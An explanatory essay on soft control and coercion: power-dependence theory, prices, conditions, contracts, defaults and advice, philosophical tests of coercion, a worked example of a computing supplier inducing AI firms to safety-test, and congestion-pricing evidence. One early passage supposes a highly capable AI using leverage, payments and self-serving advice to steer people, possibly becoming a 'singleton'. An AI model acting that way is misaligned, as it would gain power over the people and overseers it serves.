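# Soft control and coercion: how a powerful actor can get its way through prices, conditions, contracts and advice

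## What is soft control, and how does it differ from hard restriction?

Soft control steers people or firms by changing the costs, terms, defaults or information they face, while leaving them free to do what the controller would rather they didn't. Hard restriction removes the unwanted option through force, physical prevention, or a ban with punishment meant to stop the act altogether. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre can use soft control by charging drivers a daily fee, or hard restriction by putting bollards across the streets. A driver who badly needs to get in can pay the fee but can't drive through the bollards.

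Governments and companies routinely use both soft control and hard restriction, often on the same people. Economists have mostly studied prices and contracts, while lawyers have focused on licences and penalties, and philosophers on when pressure becomes coercion. The subject matters for AI governance because states and suppliers of computing capacity may want to influence the firms that build AI systems, and because a sufficiently capable AI system might one day use these methods itself.

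### What makes an actor powerful

Almost anyone can offer a neighbour ten dollars to turn the music down. To steer a whole industry or population, an actor has to control something others need, be able to afford the inducements, and be hard to avoid.

Need and avoidability are the two variables in a theory that Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built for sociology. He wrote its premise as an equation:

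P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The left side is A's power over B, which Emerson defined as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. The right side is B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier for B to reach some other way. Emerson claimed only that dependence changes in these directions, and left the exact form of the function as an empirical question.

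Power therefore belongs to a relation rather than to a single actor. The same company may have great power over a start-up that can't rent machines elsewhere and hardly any over a rival with its own data centre. The two customers differ in their exit option, meaning the best alternative open to someone who refuses the powerful actor's terms. In Emerson's example, an employee depends less on the present employer if other jobs exist, provided that taking one is not much of a burden. A long commute to the new job would reduce the advantage.

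The equation also implies ways for the weaker side to improve its position, and Emerson listed four. B can learn to want the thing less, develop other sources of it, make A care more about what B provides, or join with others in B's position so that A has nobody else to turn to, as workers do in a union. These options matter for soft control because its targets can usually do more than accept or refuse.

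Emerson's equation leaves out the powerful side's budget, which matters a good deal for soft control. Discounts cost money, and so does turning away a customer who won't accept the terms. An actor that everybody depends on may still be unable to afford an inducement large enough to persuade everybody.

Three kinds of actor can meet these conditions.

A state controls permits, public money and legal recognition, and it can pay for inducements out of taxes. People generally have to emigrate to avoid it. It is the only one of the three that can ordinarily make an act a crime, so when it uses soft control, it usually could have imposed a hard restriction instead.

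A dominant supplier controls an input, and in AI the obvious one is computing capacity. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain that developers often rent this capacity because training an advanced system takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which have a large upfront cost and are cheaper per unit at scale. They argue that suppliers are therefore well placed to act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the rules. But developers can have alternatives. Some leading AI firms run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in one country could push AI work into more lenient ones.

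The third case, a highly capable AI system, is more tentative. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, called the arrival of superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect" but held that it would transform the setting in which policy is made. Such a system might meet the conditions. If it did research or engineering far better than anyone else, it would control something others need, could earn enough to pay for their cooperation, and would be hard to do without. At the extreme, it could become a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level of a world order. Advice is the least speculative part, since people already consult AI systems before making decisions.

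### Removing an option versus making it costly

The bollard and the fee are easy to tell apart, but a fine is harder to classify because it looks like a price and comes attached to a ban. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defined a sanction as a punishment for doing what the law forbids and a price as a payment for doing what the law permits. A parking fine might be $40, the same as a parking charge, but it is a sanction because the driver was not allowed to park there.

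Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short summary of the argument, adds that a sanction makes a person's costs jump when they cross into forbidden territory, while a price has no such jump. It also acknowledges that some people treat a sanction as a price, discounting the penalty by the chance of getting caught and then deciding whether the act is still worth it. Someone who faces a $200 fine and expects to get caught one time in ten faces an average cost of $20, so for that person the ban is in effect a modest charge, whatever the legislature intended.

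A soft instrument can also work like a ban. A surcharge of ten million dollars, for example, leaves a small firm free to choose the surcharged option in name only. The distinction between soft and hard control is clear in principle but has borderline cases, so classifying an instrument requires looking at its effect on the people subject to it as well as its legal form.

The British Nuffield Council on Bioethics holds that a state pursuing health goals should minimise intrusion and coercion, and it proposed an "intervention ladder" to help judge public health policies. From the bottom, the rungs are do nothing or monitor, provide information, enable choice, change the default, offer incentives, impose disincentives, restrict choice, and eliminate choice, as in the compulsory isolation of infectious patients. Hard restriction begins roughly where the ladder passes from disincentives to restricting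 choice. The order is a useful first guess at how intrusive a measure is, but only a first guess, because it doesn't account for the measure's size. A ruinous tax, for example, can burden people more than a ban that nobody enforces.

### The five soft instruments

There is no agreed list of the ways to influence behaviour. A table in Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* collects several inventories of government tools, one of which has 62 sub-categories. Another, by Linder and Peters, has seven main headings: direct provision, subsidy, tax, contract, authority, regulation and exhortation. Those headings sort tools by what a government does. For soft control, it is more helpful to sort them by what changes for the person affected, which gives five instruments.

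A controller can use prices to change people's payoffs, making the unwanted option more expensive with a tax, fee or surcharge, or the wanted one cheaper with a subsidy or discount. Each person weighs the new price against what the option is worth to them, so the same price changes some people's choices but not others'.

Under conditional permission, the controller grants entry, a licence or money only to those who meet stated terms. Driving licences work this way, as do research grants that require the results to be public. A person who declines the terms goes without what was offered, so it matters a lot whether they have a workable alternative.

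A contract gives each side obligations it did not have before, and breaking them has consequences. Contracts often contain prices and conditions, but they also commit both sides over time, so the powerful side gives up some freedom to change its mind.

Setting a default changes what happens to a person or firm that makes no active choice, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The options and their prices can stay the same. A default norm is the social counterpart, the conduct that others expect of anyone who gives no reason for departing from it. A surgeon who skips the usual checklist may be within the rules but will still have to explain why. Behavioural economists class defaults as "nudges", a term they reserve for changes that forbid nothing and leave economic incentives roughly unchanged. Soft control is a wider category, since it includes a substantial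 tax, which isn't a nudge.

Advice works by changing what a person believes about their options, even if the options themselves stay the same. The adviser supplies information or a recommendation, and the person acts differently as a result. This form of soft control can be dishonest, because the information may be false and the recommendation may serve the adviser more than the person advised.

Norms are a slightly awkward fit in a list of tools because no single actor can simply issue one, but they belong there as a source of pressure. imaginari.es' *What things regulate?* quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's account of four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the built or technical environment. Some of these constraints can be either soft or hard. Architecture can slow a driver with a speed bump or stop the car with a wall, and law can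 tax an act or prohibit it.

### The backstop

A holdout is a person or firm that refuses to comply at any price or condition on offer. A controller that cares about these last few cases may keep a backstop, which is a hard restriction held in reserve for holdouts. For example, a government may let adults buy as many cigarettes as they are willing to pay tax on, but seize the stock of a dealer who evades the tax.

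The backstop often affects behavior even when nobody triggers it. A fee that no one can collect changes no one's costs, so a price usually depends on some means of enforcement. Emerson likewise defined power as a potential that exists in a relation whether or not anyone uses it. When everyone complies with a soft instrument that has a severe backstop, an observer can't easily tell how many people were responding to the terms and how many to the threat, and philosophers dispute which of them count as coerced.

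### Soft power is something else

"Soft control" is easily confused with "soft power", the political scientist Joseph Nye's term from his 1990 book *Bound to Lead*. Nye (2023), in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition*, defines soft power as the ability to get preferred outcomes "by attraction and persuasion rather than coercion or payment". He counts economic resources as hard power, along with military ones, so a country that buys a neighbour's vote with aid is not using soft power in his sense, though it is using soft control.

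Soft control and soft power overlap mainly in advice, which is a form of persuasion. Attraction mostly lies outside soft control, because soft control always involves someone who set out to change something, and often nobody is directing attraction. People may copy a country they admire without anyone having changed their costs or terms. Nye's examples of American soft power include Hollywood and the universities, and he told Chinese officials that most of a country's soft power comes from its civil society, not its government.

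One of Nye's warnings about soft power still applies to soft control. He insists that soft power is a descriptive concept, that bad people can have it, and that it is "not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms". Soft control likewise describes a mechanism, so the term can apply to a manipulative adviser or a supplier that cuts off credit to its critics, as well as to a sensible road charge.

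### The testing example

An invented case makes the instruments easier to compare. One supplier rents computing capacity to 100 AI firms, and it wants each firm to test its system for safety before release. Testing costs firm 1 $1,000, firm 2 $2,000, and so on in equal steps up to firm 100, for which it costs $100,000. Unprompted, none of them tests, because as each firm sees it the test is an expense with no return. The supplier could respond in any of these ways:

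- With a ban, no firm may release an untested system, and the supplier shuts down any that appears on its machines.
- With a price, the supplier adds a surcharge to the bill of every firm that releases without testing.
- With conditional permission, the supplier rents capacity only to firms that agree to test, and a firm that won't agree has to find machines elsewhere.
- With a contract, a firm promises to test every release for some years and the supplier promises a fixed rent in return.
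- With a default, the standard rental package includes a safety test, which goes ahead unless the firm opts out.
- With advice, the supplier shows each firm what failures after release are likely to cost it and recommends testing.

The example gives the firms different testing costs to show how the instruments differ in effect. An offer that easily persuades firm 3 to run the test may not persuade firm 90. In Emerson's terms, the cost of the test is the resistance the supplier has to overcome, and it is a hundred times greater for the firm with the highest cost than for the firm with the lowest. A firm may also move to another supplier and release its system untested from there, if switching costs less than either complying or paying the surcharge.

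The example also assumes, optimistically, that the supplier can tell who has tested. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that suppliers could probably work out from billing and basic technical data how much computing a customer used and whether it was training a large model. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, however, suppliers could not confirm that it had run a particular evaluation. Heim and colleagues hoped that further work on "confidential computing" could solve this problem by letting customers prove such facts without revealing sensitive data.

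## When does an offer or a condition become coercion?

Soft control leaves people able to choose what the powerful actor doesn't want, but so does robbery, since the victim can refuse to hand over her wallet and be shot. Nearly everyone agrees that the robber coerces her and that a shopkeeper with high prices doesn't coerce his customers. Explaining the difference is harder, because both the robber and the shopkeeper propose to bring about some consequence if and only if the other person acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a man in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

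If an offer or condition is coercive, courts may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed because of it, and people usually get less blame for a wrong it led them to commit. Most people also think coercion needs a special justification that ordinary bargaining does not.

### Nozick's seven conditions

Modern work on the subject starts from a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who took a definition by the legal scholars Hart and Honoré and repaired it against a series of odd cases. In the reconstruction in *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, P coerces Q into not doing A when all of these hold:

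1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive course for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for attaching the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the threatened consequence, or to make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
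7. Q would be worse off doing A and suffering the consequence than refraining and escaping it.

In the robbery, A is keeping the wallet, and all seven conditions hold.

Nozick added some of his conditions to rule out unusual cases. Suppose P shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, and Q stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead. She is only being cautious, so Nozick required that Q know about the threat. Q might also understand the threat but comply only because she hates upsetting people, so he included a condition on her reasons. He added the last condition because someone who says "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" makes it pointless for the other person to keep talking but doesn't harm them.

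The condition on P's reasons separates threats from warnings. An employer who would rather stay in business, but commits to closing if the staff vote for a union, is threatening them. An employer who would close after such a vote anyway, and tells the staff only to inform them, is warning them. It is harder to classify an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. A supplier of computing capacity can be in a similar position. If untested AI systems cost more to host, a surcharge that covers the extra cost is hard to call a threat, but one chosen to change what customers do looks much more like a threat.

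Nozick's definition covers only proposals that work through the target's choices, and only those that succeed. Locking someone in a cell is therefore not coercion in his sense, and neither is making a threat that the target defies. Both exclusions are contentious, because earlier writers treated prison as the standard example of coercion, and because whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood that day.

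### Worse off than what?

The definition relies on the word "threat", which also needs defining. The usual definition compares Q's prospects with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. A proposal is a threat if the outcome Q likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer otherwise. The robber's victim would normally keep both her wallet and her health, so being shot for keeping the wallet is worse than the baseline, and the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a travel agent goes without a holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is only making an offer.

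Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", a phrase that doesn't distinguish between what people can predict and what they are entitled to expect. He saw this problem and gave an example in which the two differ, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls canonical. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he tells the slave that he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with the predicted course of events, in which the slave would be beaten anyway, but a threat compared with the morally required course of events, in which nobody would beat him or own him at all.

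When the two baselines disagree, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the owner is threatening him. That conclusion seems right, but the reasoning behind it is shaky. Michael Gorr, another philosopher, asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. But if they always mattered, a power company that cut off people who didn't pay would be coercing them, since they would no doubt prefer free electricity.

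Under the predicted baseline, whether a proposal is a threat or an offer also depends heavily on past dealings. Nozick discussed a drug dealer who tells a regular customer that he will withhold the usual supply unless the customer beats someone up. This counts as a threat because the customer could expect to get the drugs, but the same proposal can be an offer to someone with no such expectation. The handout's author questions whether the dealer is making a threat, and compares him with a shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it sharply. The new price may be unfair, but it's odd to call it a threat. Powerful suppliers usually have customers already, so the same new condition could count as a threat to an old customer and an offer to a new one.

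### Wertheimer's appeal to rights

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, the standard starting point for later work, set the baseline by morality alone. He argued that P threatens Q when P proposes to make Q worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, unless she does what P demands. For the threat to be coercive, Q must also have no reasonable choice but to give in, because a wrongful threat can still be trivial. What is reasonable depends on what P demands. In Kiener's examples, a person may not kill to stop their flowers being trampled, but may be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm.

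This test handles the slave case without a tie-break, since it doesn't matter how often the owner has beaten the slave before. It also distinguishes a boss who says "sleep with me or I'll fire you" from one who says "do your job or I'll fire you", which a test based on the size of the loss can't do.

Nobody can apply the test without already knowing what people have a right to. Critics call this circular, or at least backwards, because they want to use the fact that some threats are coercive to explain what is wrong with them. There is also no agreed theory of rights to rely on. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, found little agreement on the moral standard and almost no sustained effort to defend one within a wider theory, although he thought Wertheimer had come closest.

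Law enforcement poses a further problem for the rights test. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, compared a gunman robbing a passer-by with a policeman who stops him by threatening to shoot. Both use much the same technique. But the gunman has no right to go on robbing people, so on a strict reading of the rights test the policeman isn't coercing him. Wertheimer accepted that coercion could be justified, while the legal philosopher William Edmundson argued that a rights-based theory, properly understood, leaves no room for justified coercion. Anderson rejects this conclusion because states stop private groups from using threats to enforce even admirable aims, and it is difficult to explain why without a concept that covers the technique whatever its purpose.

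Wertheimer developed his test largely from American legal cases on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent, where the law has already settled many of the relevant rights. The test works well in those cases, but it is much less helpful when a powerful actor is new and nobody has decided what it owes the people who depend on it.

### The millionaire, the throffer and the spring

In 1986, Joel Feinberg imagined a lecherous millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child, on the condition that she sleeps with him. The child would die without his help, so the offer improves her position compared with what would otherwise happen. It also improves her position compared with the moral baseline, unless he already owed her the money. So although the offer is repugnant, it is not coercive under either Nozick's test or Wertheimer's.

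Feinberg thought the mother was coerced. He judged coercion by the pressure on the person choosing, without using a baseline. On his view, the mother "has no choice" but to comply or suffer something she finds unacceptable. This test is hard to limit. Exceptionally tempting offers can create as much pressure as threats, yet people who have done terrible things for fame or money aren't excused because they were tempted. Feinberg's approach also implies that someone terrified of being patted on the back can be coerced by the threat of a pat.

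David Zimmerman's answer lies in between and seems the most useful for judging soft control. He asked what Q's situation would be if P weren't interfering with it. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island. If the person is just stranded, the employer is exploiting a misfortune. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, the offer is coercive, because it should be compared with the life this person could have had on the mainland. By the same reasoning, the millionaire would be coercing the mother if he had persuaded a charity not to help her. Some philosophers would say that the coercion in such cases lies in blocking the alternatives rather than in the offer, but this disagreement is mostly about words.

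A throffer is an offer joined to a threat, such as "test your system and I'll take $10,000 off your bill; release it untested and I'll add $10,000". The baseline method counts it as a threat because the penalty would leave the firm worse off than it would normally be. This is logical, but it has the silly result that a million-dollar reward with a one-dollar penalty attached is also a threat. Wertheimer's requirement that the target have no reasonable choice keeps this package from counting as coercion, since the target can reasonably refuse and lose the dollar.

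The economist Friedrich Hayek generally denied that a seller's terms could be coercive, but in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he made an exception for a monopolist who owns the spring in an oasis. People have settled there expecting water at a reasonable price, and then the other sources dry up, so they must do whatever the owner demands or die. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* quotes part of Hayek's objection to coercion, that it "prevents a person from using his mental powers to the full". The spring's owner can do this to a whole settlement by making people work on his plans instead of their own.

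On the predicted baseline, the owner threatens the settlers if he used to sell them water cheaply and now demands obedience for it. But for a traveller who arrives from the desert the next day and has no history with him, the same terms are an offer. Wertheimer's test avoids this oddity, but its result depends on whether people have a right to water at a reasonable price. Ordinary ownership doesn't give them that right. John Locke's theory of property might, because he allowed people to claim natural resources only where they left "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick drew on this condition to argue that the owner of the last water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes.

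Joan McGregor emphasized bargaining power. In her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it decides to take advantage of two things: the weaker party depends on it, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with, and it can influence whether the weaker party suffers significant harm. The spring's owner clearly meets these conditions, and McGregor didn't require that he caused the drought.

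### Pressure or power

Anderson calls the approach shared by Nozick, Wertheimer and Feinberg the "pressure" approach, because it explains coercion by how a threat changes the advantages and disadvantages of the target's options. He prefers an older "enforcement" approach, in which coercion is the use of power to stop other people from acting. Handcuffing and imprisoning people are central examples. A threat is another use of this power, and it works because someone who can stop you from doing almost anything can make obedience a condition of doing whatever else you want.

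The pressure approach doesn't explain why some threats put real pressure on people and others don't, as one of Anderson's examples shows. Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50. Whether this puts real pressure on Jones depends on whether he can lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or call the police. It also depends on what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones had refused, since doing so might then bring him only trouble. Making a threat credible, unlike merely stating it, normally requires an advantage in power.

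The approach also treats fines differently. A private club may impose larger penalties than a parking authority, but a member who stops caring about the club can ignore them, and the club can only expel him. If a driver ignores a parking ticket, the state can keep raising the penalties until it has stopped him from doing many other things. So for Anderson even a small state fine is coercive, and so is a law that no longer makes anyone feel pressure. Few people in rich Western countries consciously decide each day not to smoke opium, partly because coercive prohibition has removed it from the options they think about.

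Economic power counts too, but only when it is unusually concentrated. On this view, refusing to trade with someone is coercive when one firm or a few colluding firms can keep that person from a crucial good. Anderson's list of such goods includes food, water, land, housing, banking, medical care and employment. The owner of the only spring counts as coercive, but the millionaire probably doesn't, as long as he neither caused the mother's poverty nor controls every source of help. Anderson distinguishes sharply between finding someone in need and causing that need.

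An advantage of the enforcement approach is that we can use it to identify the central cases without first deciding who is in the right. The policeman and the gunman both coerce, and whether they should is a separate question. The approach also draws attention to standing power, which can be worrying even if nobody uses it (a complaint known as domination). But Anderson admits that power is hard to measure, and his requirement that it be broad is vague. A blackmailer with one embarrassing secret, for example, can't prevent his victim from doing very much, so he may not meet the requirement. Anderson treats blackmail over the victim's own bad behaviour as a lesser matter, though it may be serious for the victim.

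### Does property make every bargain coercive?

The spring's owner doesn't have to guard the water himself, because the state will enforce his right to it. Anderson notes that once a state physically enforces ownership, owners can constrain other people by denying them access to goods. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had developed this idea much further in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923).

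Hale started with a hungry person and food that belongs to somebody else. The law forbids this person to eat the food, but the owner can lift the prohibition for a price. Most people need wages to pay that price, and growing food instead takes land, which also has owners. So the hungry person accepts some employer's terms because the state would use force against anyone who took the food without paying. On Hale's analysis, an employer who seems only to offer a benefit is also offering a way to escape a legal threat.

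Workers can also withhold their labour and customers their money, so Hale saw bargaining as mutual coercion in which each side's income reflects its strength. He didn't mean this as a condemnation. He thought that people who admitted how much force lay behind the market would stop treating its results as natural and judge them on their merits.

The standard reply is that if every bargain is coercive, we can no longer use the word to distinguish buying bread from handing a wallet to a robber. Anderson makes a similar complaint about the pressure approach. If any announced disadvantage counts as coercion, a teacher who marks down late homework is coercing the class, and coercion becomes a "catchall term" for a common and often trivial interaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that merchants and customers exchange goods because the law prevents them from taking what they want.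 This background enforcement makes it possible to tell coerced dealings from uncoerced ones.

This is a good reason not to use the word as Hale did, but his main point still holds. When a supplier turns a firm away, the firm goes without the machines only because the law stops it from using them without permission. The baseline for judging the refusal already contains decisions about who owns what, so calling it neutral takes an argument. Bargains also still differ in degree, because a hungry person can refuse a baker's terms far more easily in a town with a hundred bakers than in a town with one.

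### Paying firms to test, or charging those that don't

The supplier in the earlier example wants 100 AI firms to safety-test their systems, which costs firm 1 $1,000, firm 2 $2,000 and so on. It might pay $80,500 to each firm that tests, or charge $80,500 to each firm that releases a system without testing.

More generally, let s be the payment for testing and t the charge for not testing. A firm whose test costs c ends up with s − c if it tests and −t if it doesn't, so if it cares only about money and has nowhere else to go, it tests when c < s + t. Both schemes make s + t equal to $80,500, and both therefore lead firms 1 to 80 to test. So would a throffer that splits the sum into a payment of $40,250 and a charge of $40,250. The schemes differ only in where they leave the firms, compared with having no scheme at all:

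| Firm | Payment only | Charge only | Half payment, half charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 10 (tests) | +$70,500 | −$10,000 | +$30,250 |
| Firm 50 (tests) | +$30,500 | −$50,000 | −$9,750 |
| Firm 90 (does not test) | $0 | −$80,500 | −$40,250 |

Every firm is $80,500 worse off under the charge than under the payment, whether it tests or not, so the charge is equivalent to the payment plus a flat levy of $80,500 on each of the 100 firms.

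On the predicted baseline, the payment is an offer and the charge is a threat. Under Nozick's full definition, the supplier that charges coerces firms 1 to 80, which test their systems to avoid paying, but not firm 90, which releases its system untested and pays. This is strange because firm 1 loses only $1,000, while firm 90 loses $80,500.

The predicted baseline is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the supplier raises every firm's bill by $80,500 in January and waits for everyone to get used to it. In June it announces an $80,500 discount for firms that test. On its own, the June announcement is an offer, but the two steps together are the same as the charge. Zimmerman's baseline is harder to manipulate because it excludes the supplier's own efforts to make the alternative worse, at least if raising the bill counts as interference.

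For Wertheimer, whether the supplier is coercing the firms depends on what the firms have a right to. A surcharge halfway through a fixed-rent contract threatens to violate their rights, but a surcharge after the contract has run out does not, if the supplier is then free to set a new price. Even when the supplier does make a threat, a firm that can go to court or to another supplier may have a reasonable alternative to giving in.

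Feinberg's approach has trouble distinguishing the two schemes. Under either one, Firm 50 is $30,500 better off if it tests, so its financial incentive is the same. A loss may feel worse than a missed gain of the same size, so the charge may put somewhat more pressure on managers, but that difference would lie in their feelings.

Under Anderson's approach, either scheme would probably not count as coercion while firms can get capacity elsewhere. Suppose another supplier doesn't ask for tests and moving to it costs $5,000. A firm facing the surcharge can test, pay or leave, and it will choose the cheapest option. Firms 1 to 4 test, the other 95 after firm 5 leave, and firm 5 could do either at the same cost. No firm loses more than $5,000, however large the surcharge. The payment works as before, since a firm can turn down the money without leaving.

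If there is no other supplier, a firm that leaves has to close down, so the charge has its full effect. The supplier could raise it above $100,000 and get every firm to test. It could also attach a similar charge to an unrelated demand, up to the point where a firm would rather close. By Nozick's test, firm 50 is now coerced, because it tests to escape the charge. It was not coerced when it could leave and release its system untested. By Wertheimer's test, the firm still has no right to the old price even though it has lost its reasonable alternative, so the charge is coercive only if the supplier owes its customers service on fair terms, as the law often requires of a water company. Zimmerman would ask why the supplier has no rivals, and in particular whether it got rid of them. McGregor's test is less clear than it looks, because her examples of significant evils were losses of life, health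 and security, and bankruptcy may or may not belong with them.

Anderson's verdict changes the most. Computing capacity isn't on his list of crucial goods, but an AI firm can do little without it, so a sole supplier can prevent most of the firm's work. The supplier uses that power when it threatens to disconnect a firm that won't pay the charge. It still doesn't use that power when it offers the payment, provided that a firm that declines can keep its machines on the old terms.

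A court might still refuse to release firm 50 from a testing contract that it signed to escape the charge. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman has argued that no single conception of coercion serves every purpose. Kiener illustrates why with a threat to break someone's window, which may be a wrongful interference but too minor to excuse a killing or invalidate consent to a contract. Similarly, firm 50 could have a fair complaint against a sole supplier without being entitled to get out of the contract. Courts use different tests again to decide whether a government's funding conditions are coercive.

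## How do prices change behaviour without forbidding anything?

A supplier that charges an extra $80,500 for every untested release needs a reason for choosing that figure. The standard one in economics comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people do too much of something when part of its cost falls on others, and that a tax equal to that cost would correct the problem. Economists now call this a corrective or Pigouvian charge. Each person still decides whether to act, and will go ahead only if the act is worth more to them than the harm it does to everybody else.

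Driving is the usual example. O'Shaughnessy, in *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, estimates that each minute a car spends in the core of Manhattan delays the vehicles around it by two minutes in total. Without a charge, the driver has no financial reason to consider this delay.

### Setting the charge equal to the harm

Suppose each untested release does $80,500 of harm to people outside the firm, and the supplier charges that amount for each one. As before, firms 1 to 80 test, spending a total of $3.24 million. The other 20 release their systems untested and pay a total of $1.61 million, which equals the harm they do.

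A rule requiring all 100 firms to test would cost them $5.05 million. The tests at firms 81 to 100 would cost $1.81 million and avoid only $1.61 million of harm.

| | Firms that test | Cost of tests | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | $0 | $8.05 million | $8.05 million |
| Charge of $80,500 | 80 | $3.24 million | $1.61 million | $4.85 million |
| Rule for all firms | 100 | $5.05 million | $0 | $5.05 million |

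The total leaves out the charges themselves, because they move money from the firms to the supplier without using anything up.

Compared with doing nothing, the charge saves $3.2 million and the rule saves $3 million. That $200,000 difference is small, but it would be far larger if a few firms faced testing costs in the millions.

A more general advantage of the charge is that the supplier doesn't need to know what a test costs any particular firm. If the supplier tried to get the same result by ordering the 80 firms with the cheapest tests to run them, every firm would have a reason to exaggerate its cost, which would gain it nothing under the charge.

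The supplier needs to know the harm to set the right charge. At a charge of $60,500, only 60 firms test and the total rises to $5.05 million, the same as under the rule. This is why economists debate whether to fix a price or a quantity when the harm is uncertain.

The supplier also has to want to charge for the harm. A supplier that cared only about revenue would charge about $50,000, which would bring in the most money, roughly $2.5 million, but leave about half the systems untested. Even at the right price, 20 systems go untested, and the people they hurt get nothing unless somebody passes the money on to them. Some of those people might refuse any amount of money for that kind of harm.

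### Stockholm's road charge

Road tolls give some of the best field evidence on charges, because cities can count cars. Stockholm ran a toll trial from January to July 2006 and held a referendum that September. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (€1 to €2) each time they crossed a line around the inner city, depending on the time of day, up to 60 kronor a day. Evenings and weekends were free. Hamilton's *Congestion Charges in Stockholm* recounts that the Social Democrats had promised "No Tolls" before the 2002 election, but the Greens held the balance of power and threatened to support the other side unless they got the charge.

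Traffic across Stockholm's charging line fell by about 22%, against a target of 10–15%, according to a summary of *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009). That's a large response to a charge of at most €6 a day. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect had grown slightly by mid-2011, after controlling for outside factors, which suggests that drivers didn't get used to paying and go back to their cars.

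Raising an existing charge seems to achieve less than introducing one. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review after ten years, concludes that varying the charge by day and season would have a limited effect on traffic volume. It also finds that drivers respond less at peak times than off-peak. Over the long run, drivers became more sensitive to the price in Stockholm and less sensitive in Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in 2013. Gothenburg is more sparsely populated and depends more on cars, so its drivers may have had fewer good alternatives.

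Public opinion changed along with the traffic. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that opinion of the charge worsened between the decision and the start of the trial, then shifted over the following years from two-thirds against to more than two-thirds in favour. Non-drivers enjoying quieter streets can't account for all of this change, because support also rose among people who regularly paid the charge, from a low of 15% to 53%, according to figures Eliasson gave in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*.

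Later trends in support are less clear. The ten-year review reports that support was still rising in Stockholm and falling in Gothenburg, while *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports a slight decline after both cities revised their systems. Stockholm also started charging people while most of them objected, so their later approval doesn't mean they consented beforehand.

### New York's toll

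Since 5 January 2025, most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in peak hours, and a quarter of that overnight. Trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60 in peak hours, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip, and passengers of services such as Uber pay $1.50.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the toll and spends the proceeds on public transport, so it has an interest in good results. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that vehicle entries between January and October 2025 were 11% lower than they would have been without the toll. The MTA based its estimate of entries without the toll on October counts from 2022 and 2023, about 640,000 vehicles a day, adjusted for the season.

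The timing of trips is stronger evidence that the toll changed behaviour. On weekdays, entries rose only between 4 and 5 a.m., the hour before the peak toll begins, and fell most between 5 and 7 a.m. Some people evidently travelled earlier to avoid the peak toll.

The toll had little effect on trucks. Their weekday entries fell by about 2%, and the MTA saw no similar bunching around the start and end of the peak toll, even though a large truck pays $21.60 by day and $5.40 at night. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) is more positive and cites Cornell researchers who thought trucking companies might have cut trips or moved them to quieter hours. Taxis and ride-hailing cars increased their share of entries by about five percentage points, perhaps because their passengers pay the toll in small amounts.

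Estimates of the toll's effect on traffic speed differ a lot. The MTA reports a 4.6% rise over the previous year, in the zone and on the untolled highways beside it. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain inside the zone at 11%. It uses Google Maps data and a synthetic control, an estimate of how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, made by combining data from other places. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, put the gain at 15%. O'Shaughnessy, who supports the toll, found from taxi and Uber records that speeds were barely higher than a year before.

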